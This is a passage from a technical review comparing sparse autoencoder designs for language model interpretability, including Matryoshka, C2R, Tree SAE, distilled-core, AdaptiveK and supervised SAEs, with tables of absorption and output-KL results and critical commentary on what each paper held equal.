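With the Matryoshka reconstruction inserted, the model's loss was close to its loss with the other designs, especially at higher L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may therefore capture the model's representations better. A simpler reading is that the variance missing from the reconstruction mattered little to later layers, which receive the reconstruction and not the latents.

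Matryoshka SAEs score low on feature recovery in SynthSAEBench, which is a reason for caution here. Tilted columns could explain part of this, since they lower the recovery score even if the animal latent fires on every animal.

### Penalising latents that overlap

Jin and colleagues' C2R method keeps a single reconstruction and adds a penalty on pairs of latents, computed over a whole batch. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder column is most similar, then multiplies the pair's penalty by the squared cosine similarity, or by zero if the cosine is negative. To save time, the program searches for each latent's partner within random blocks of 8,192 latents and applies the penalty only every fifth step.

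The cosine factor matters more than the theory behind the method suggests. In the elephant example, the complete penalty is lowest for a clean code only because the cosine factor rewards pushing similar columns apart. The pair penalty alone is lowest at 40% absorption. Multiplying it by the cosine factor gives 0 without absorption, because the two columns are then perpendicular, 2.1 at 40% absorption and 8.1 at full absorption.

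OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar columns without using the latents' values. Over five training runs at an L0 of 100, OrtSAE cut absorption on Gemma 2 2B from 0.191 to 0.082, and C2R cut it to 0.066. Their 95% intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether consistency across the batch adds much.

Jin and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0. SAEBench's KL score is one minus the output KL divided by the output KL from zero ablation, which makes it possible to calculate how much each method changed the output KL relative to BatchTopK:

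| Model and layer | Absorption: BatchTopK | Absorption: Matryoshka | Absorption: C2R | Output-KL ratio: Matryoshka | Output-KL ratio: C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 (five runs) | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Same, twice the training text | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Same, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
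| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.17 | 1.14 |

According to the paper's text, C2R has the lowest absorption in the five-run test and on Llama, but in the reported numbers Matryoshka has the lowest in both cases. Matryoshka's absorption is lower than C2R's in every row except Qwen, where BatchTopK already had almost no absorption.

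C2R's advantage over Matryoshka is its smaller effect on the output. In the five-run test, Matryoshka raised output KL about 6% above BatchTopK's, with non-overlapping intervals, while C2R lowered it slightly. At layer 20 of Gemma, however, both methods lowered the KL by 7%. Only the first row has intervals, so small differences in the other rows may be noise.

Jin and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 5, absorption fell from 0.193 to 0.059 and the KL score barely changed. At a weight of 10, absorption fell to 0.043, but output KL rose by 29%. Concentration therefore conflicted with frozen-network compatibility only at the highest weight. They chose 5 because it was the largest weight that did no harm.

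The cosine factor has to be selective for this to work. Without it, the penalty also discouraged unrelated latents from firing, and output KL was almost four times BatchTopK's. The SAE trained with this penalty had the best automated interpretability score in the test, 0.987, so a high score does not guarantee a usable reconstruction.

The paper claims that C2R preserves "reconstruction fidelity", which it measures by the model's loss and output KL after the autoencoder is inserted. It does not report squared error or explained variance, or test refitted readouts. C2R's decoder columns are also much less similar to each other than Matryoshka's, but this is weak evidence of better concepts because the training loss directly rewards dissimilar columns. On tests that remove latents, C2R came second to Matryoshka, scoring 0.105 against 0.117 on spurious correlation removal and 0.023 against 0.037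 on TPP.

### Tying latents into a tree

Matryoshka training makes a general latent useful in every group but doesn't specify which narrower latents it generalizes. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds that relation into the SAE. Most latents have a parent and can fire only on tokens where that parent fires. As in Matryoshka training, the loss requires the first levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

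If "elephant" is a child of "animal", the animal latent can no longer be inactive when the elephant latent fires. But the rule only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so the parent could fire at 0.01 while the child supplies the rest of the animal direction. The nested loss discourages this because the first level would then reconstruct elephants badly.

Cao and colleagues found a real case in which two latents fired together although their concepts were unrelated. One latent responded to words for time, such as "today" and "morning". The other, for "Republican" and "Democrat", fired only where the time latent also fired, but the time latent was only weakly active there. They therefore also use a probe to find the direction of the child's concept and check whether the parent's decoder column points towards it. More pairs passed this check in Tree SAEs than in other designs,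 although some still failed.

Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so the program revises it during training. Every few thousand steps, the program moves dead latents (those that have stopped firing) to parents whose tokens have a large total error. Halfway through training, it detaches the remaining dead latents from their parents.

The tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and four L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs showed about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. They also explained more variance and raised the model's loss less than either. With 49,000 latents, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on the concept measures, and with 6,000 they did better on most of them.

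Restricting which latents can fire improved reconstruction, possibly because it makes the encoder more capable. An ordinary latent needs a high threshold to avoid firing on unrelated tokens, but a child latent can have a low one because its parent has already excluded many of those tokens. The result suggests that low absorption does not require the worse reconstruction seen in Matryoshka SAEs. However, it comes from one layer of a small model, and Tree SAEs had more dead latents than the others.

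The same study tested a matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. It had the best reconstruction and lowest loss, but worse absorption and splitting than plain TopK. Its L0 varied from token to token, so the comparison was not exactly matched.

### Keeping latents that affect the output

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that remain useful when an SAE is trained again. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest reconstruction by

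$$A_j = \text{99th percentile over tokens of } \left\lvert z_j\; g \cdot \frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert} \right\rvert$$

where $g$ is the same loss gradient that gradient SAEs use to rank latents. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copy the encoder rows of this core into a new SAE, freeze them and train everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been in the core in both of the last two rounds.

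The score favours common concepts. If the percentile covers all sampled tokens, as the formula implies, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of them scores zero, however strongly it affects the output when it fires. The procedure is therefore unlikely to keep a good detector of a rare concept. The result also depends on L0. Large numbers of latents carried over from round to round only when L0 was 160 or 320.

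New SAEs built around a core of the 197 latents matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, most clearly absorption and RAVEL, but automated interpretability fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. The sparsity limit did not apply to the core. Martin-Linares and Ling reduced the limit on the other latents in proportion to the core's size, but 197 is so small a share of 65,536 that a limit of 40 stayed at 40, and any core latents that fired were added to those 40. They plotted scores against the measured L0, and a control that applied the limit to the core too showed similar overall trends.

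To test whether the core was special, they also replaced it with 197 random encoder rows. The new SAE almost stopped using the random rows but kept using the distilled ones. This is a lenient test, since nearly any trained latent would be more useful than a random direction. A better baseline would be the 197 most active latents from one ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

### Letting the number of latents vary

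When a token contains more features than the SAE can activate latents for, absorption frees a latent for another feature. Allowing more active latents on such tokens should weaken the incentive for absorption. AdaptiveK, by Yao and colleagues, varies the number of active latents in this way, although it aims to improve reconstruction and reduce tuning rather than to lower absorption.

They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from an activation. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The SAE converts the predicted rating $c$ into a number of latents:

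$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)}}$$

In a made-up example where $k$ ranges from 20 to 320, $c$ ranges from 0 to 10 and the steepness $s$ is 10, a text rated 2 gets 34 latents, one rated 5 gets 170 and one rated 8 gets 306.

Yao and colleagues report that their method outperforms fixed-sparsity SAEs on reconstruction, explained variance and interpretability across ten language models. BatchTopK is the most relevant alternative, because it also gives some tokens more latents than others, using only the latents' own scores. A rating of the text is a rough guide to how many latents one token needs. For example, the word "the" may need few latents even in a difficult legal argument, and a name may need many even in a simple story.

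### What the comparisons held equal

The table lists the results each paper emphasises for the three properties. It uses explained variance as a proxy for information preservation because none of the five papers presents readouts refitted on the reconstruction as a main result.

| Method | Information | Concentration | Frozen network | Same L0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Explained variance slightly lower | Absorption, splitting, few-latent probes and concept removal better | Loss similar, especially at high L0 | Yes |
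| C2R | Gap: no squared error or explained variance | Absorption and concept removal better; gap: few-latent probes | Output KL about equal in most settings | Yes |
| Tree SAE | Explained variance higher than TopK and Matryoshka | Absorption and splitting better than TopK, similar to Matryoshka | Loss lower than TopK and Matryoshka | Yes |
| Distilled core | Gap: no gain singled out | Absorption better than Matryoshka | Gap: no gain singled out | Only in a control |
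| AdaptiveK | Explained variance higher | Interpretability better; gap: absorption is not a headline result | Gap: loss after insertion is not a headline result | Varies by input |

C2R comes closest to showing a gain in concentration with everything else held equal, but only if reconstruction is measured by output KL. Tree SAEs improved on TopK in all three columns at the same L0. Matryoshka greatly reduced absorption, a result Jin and colleagues reproduced over five runs, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Losing two points of explained variance could be harmless to readouts or remove a weak concept entirely, and the only way to find out is to refit the readouts.

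### Binding latents to labels

In all of these methods, training determines which concepts get a latent. Supervised SAEs instead use labels to decide this in advance. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle et al., 2025) conditions chosen latents on labelled concepts during training, and ClassifSAE (Le Bail et al.) trains an SAE together with a text classifier.

A simple version of the idea reserves latent $j$ for "animal" and adds a classification loss to the usual one:

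$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}} - \beta \left[\, y \ln \sigma(s_j) + (1 - y) \ln\left(1 - \sigma(s_j)\right) \right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 on animal tokens and 0 elsewhere, $s_j$ is the latent's score before the sparsity rule, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the classification loss. If absorption lowers the score on an elephant token from 2 to −2, the classification loss on that token rises from 0.13 to 2.13. The classification loss penalises absorption directly, without nested groups or a tree.

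The classification term trains the latent's encoder row in the same way as a linear probe. A single latent should therefore be able to classify a labelled concept almost as well as a probe, unlike the first-letter latents in the open Gemma SAEs. But a high score on that concept would show only that the training worked, and the latent can learn the same shortcuts as a probe.

The classification term also doesn't stop other latents from carrying the concept. The unlabelled latents could reconstruct the whole animal direction while latent $j$'s decoder column adds almost nothing. Latent $j$ would then detect animals perfectly, but setting it to zero would barely change the model's output.

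How much supervision worsens reconstruction depends on how many labelled concepts occur together. If a token contains five of them and the SAE may use 32 latents, the labels determine up to five of the 32, even if other latents would reduce the error more. Unlabelled concepts are not protected from absorption and may have fewer latents left to represent them. A supervised SAE is therefore much better suited to monitoring or editing a short list of known concepts than to discovering unknown ones.
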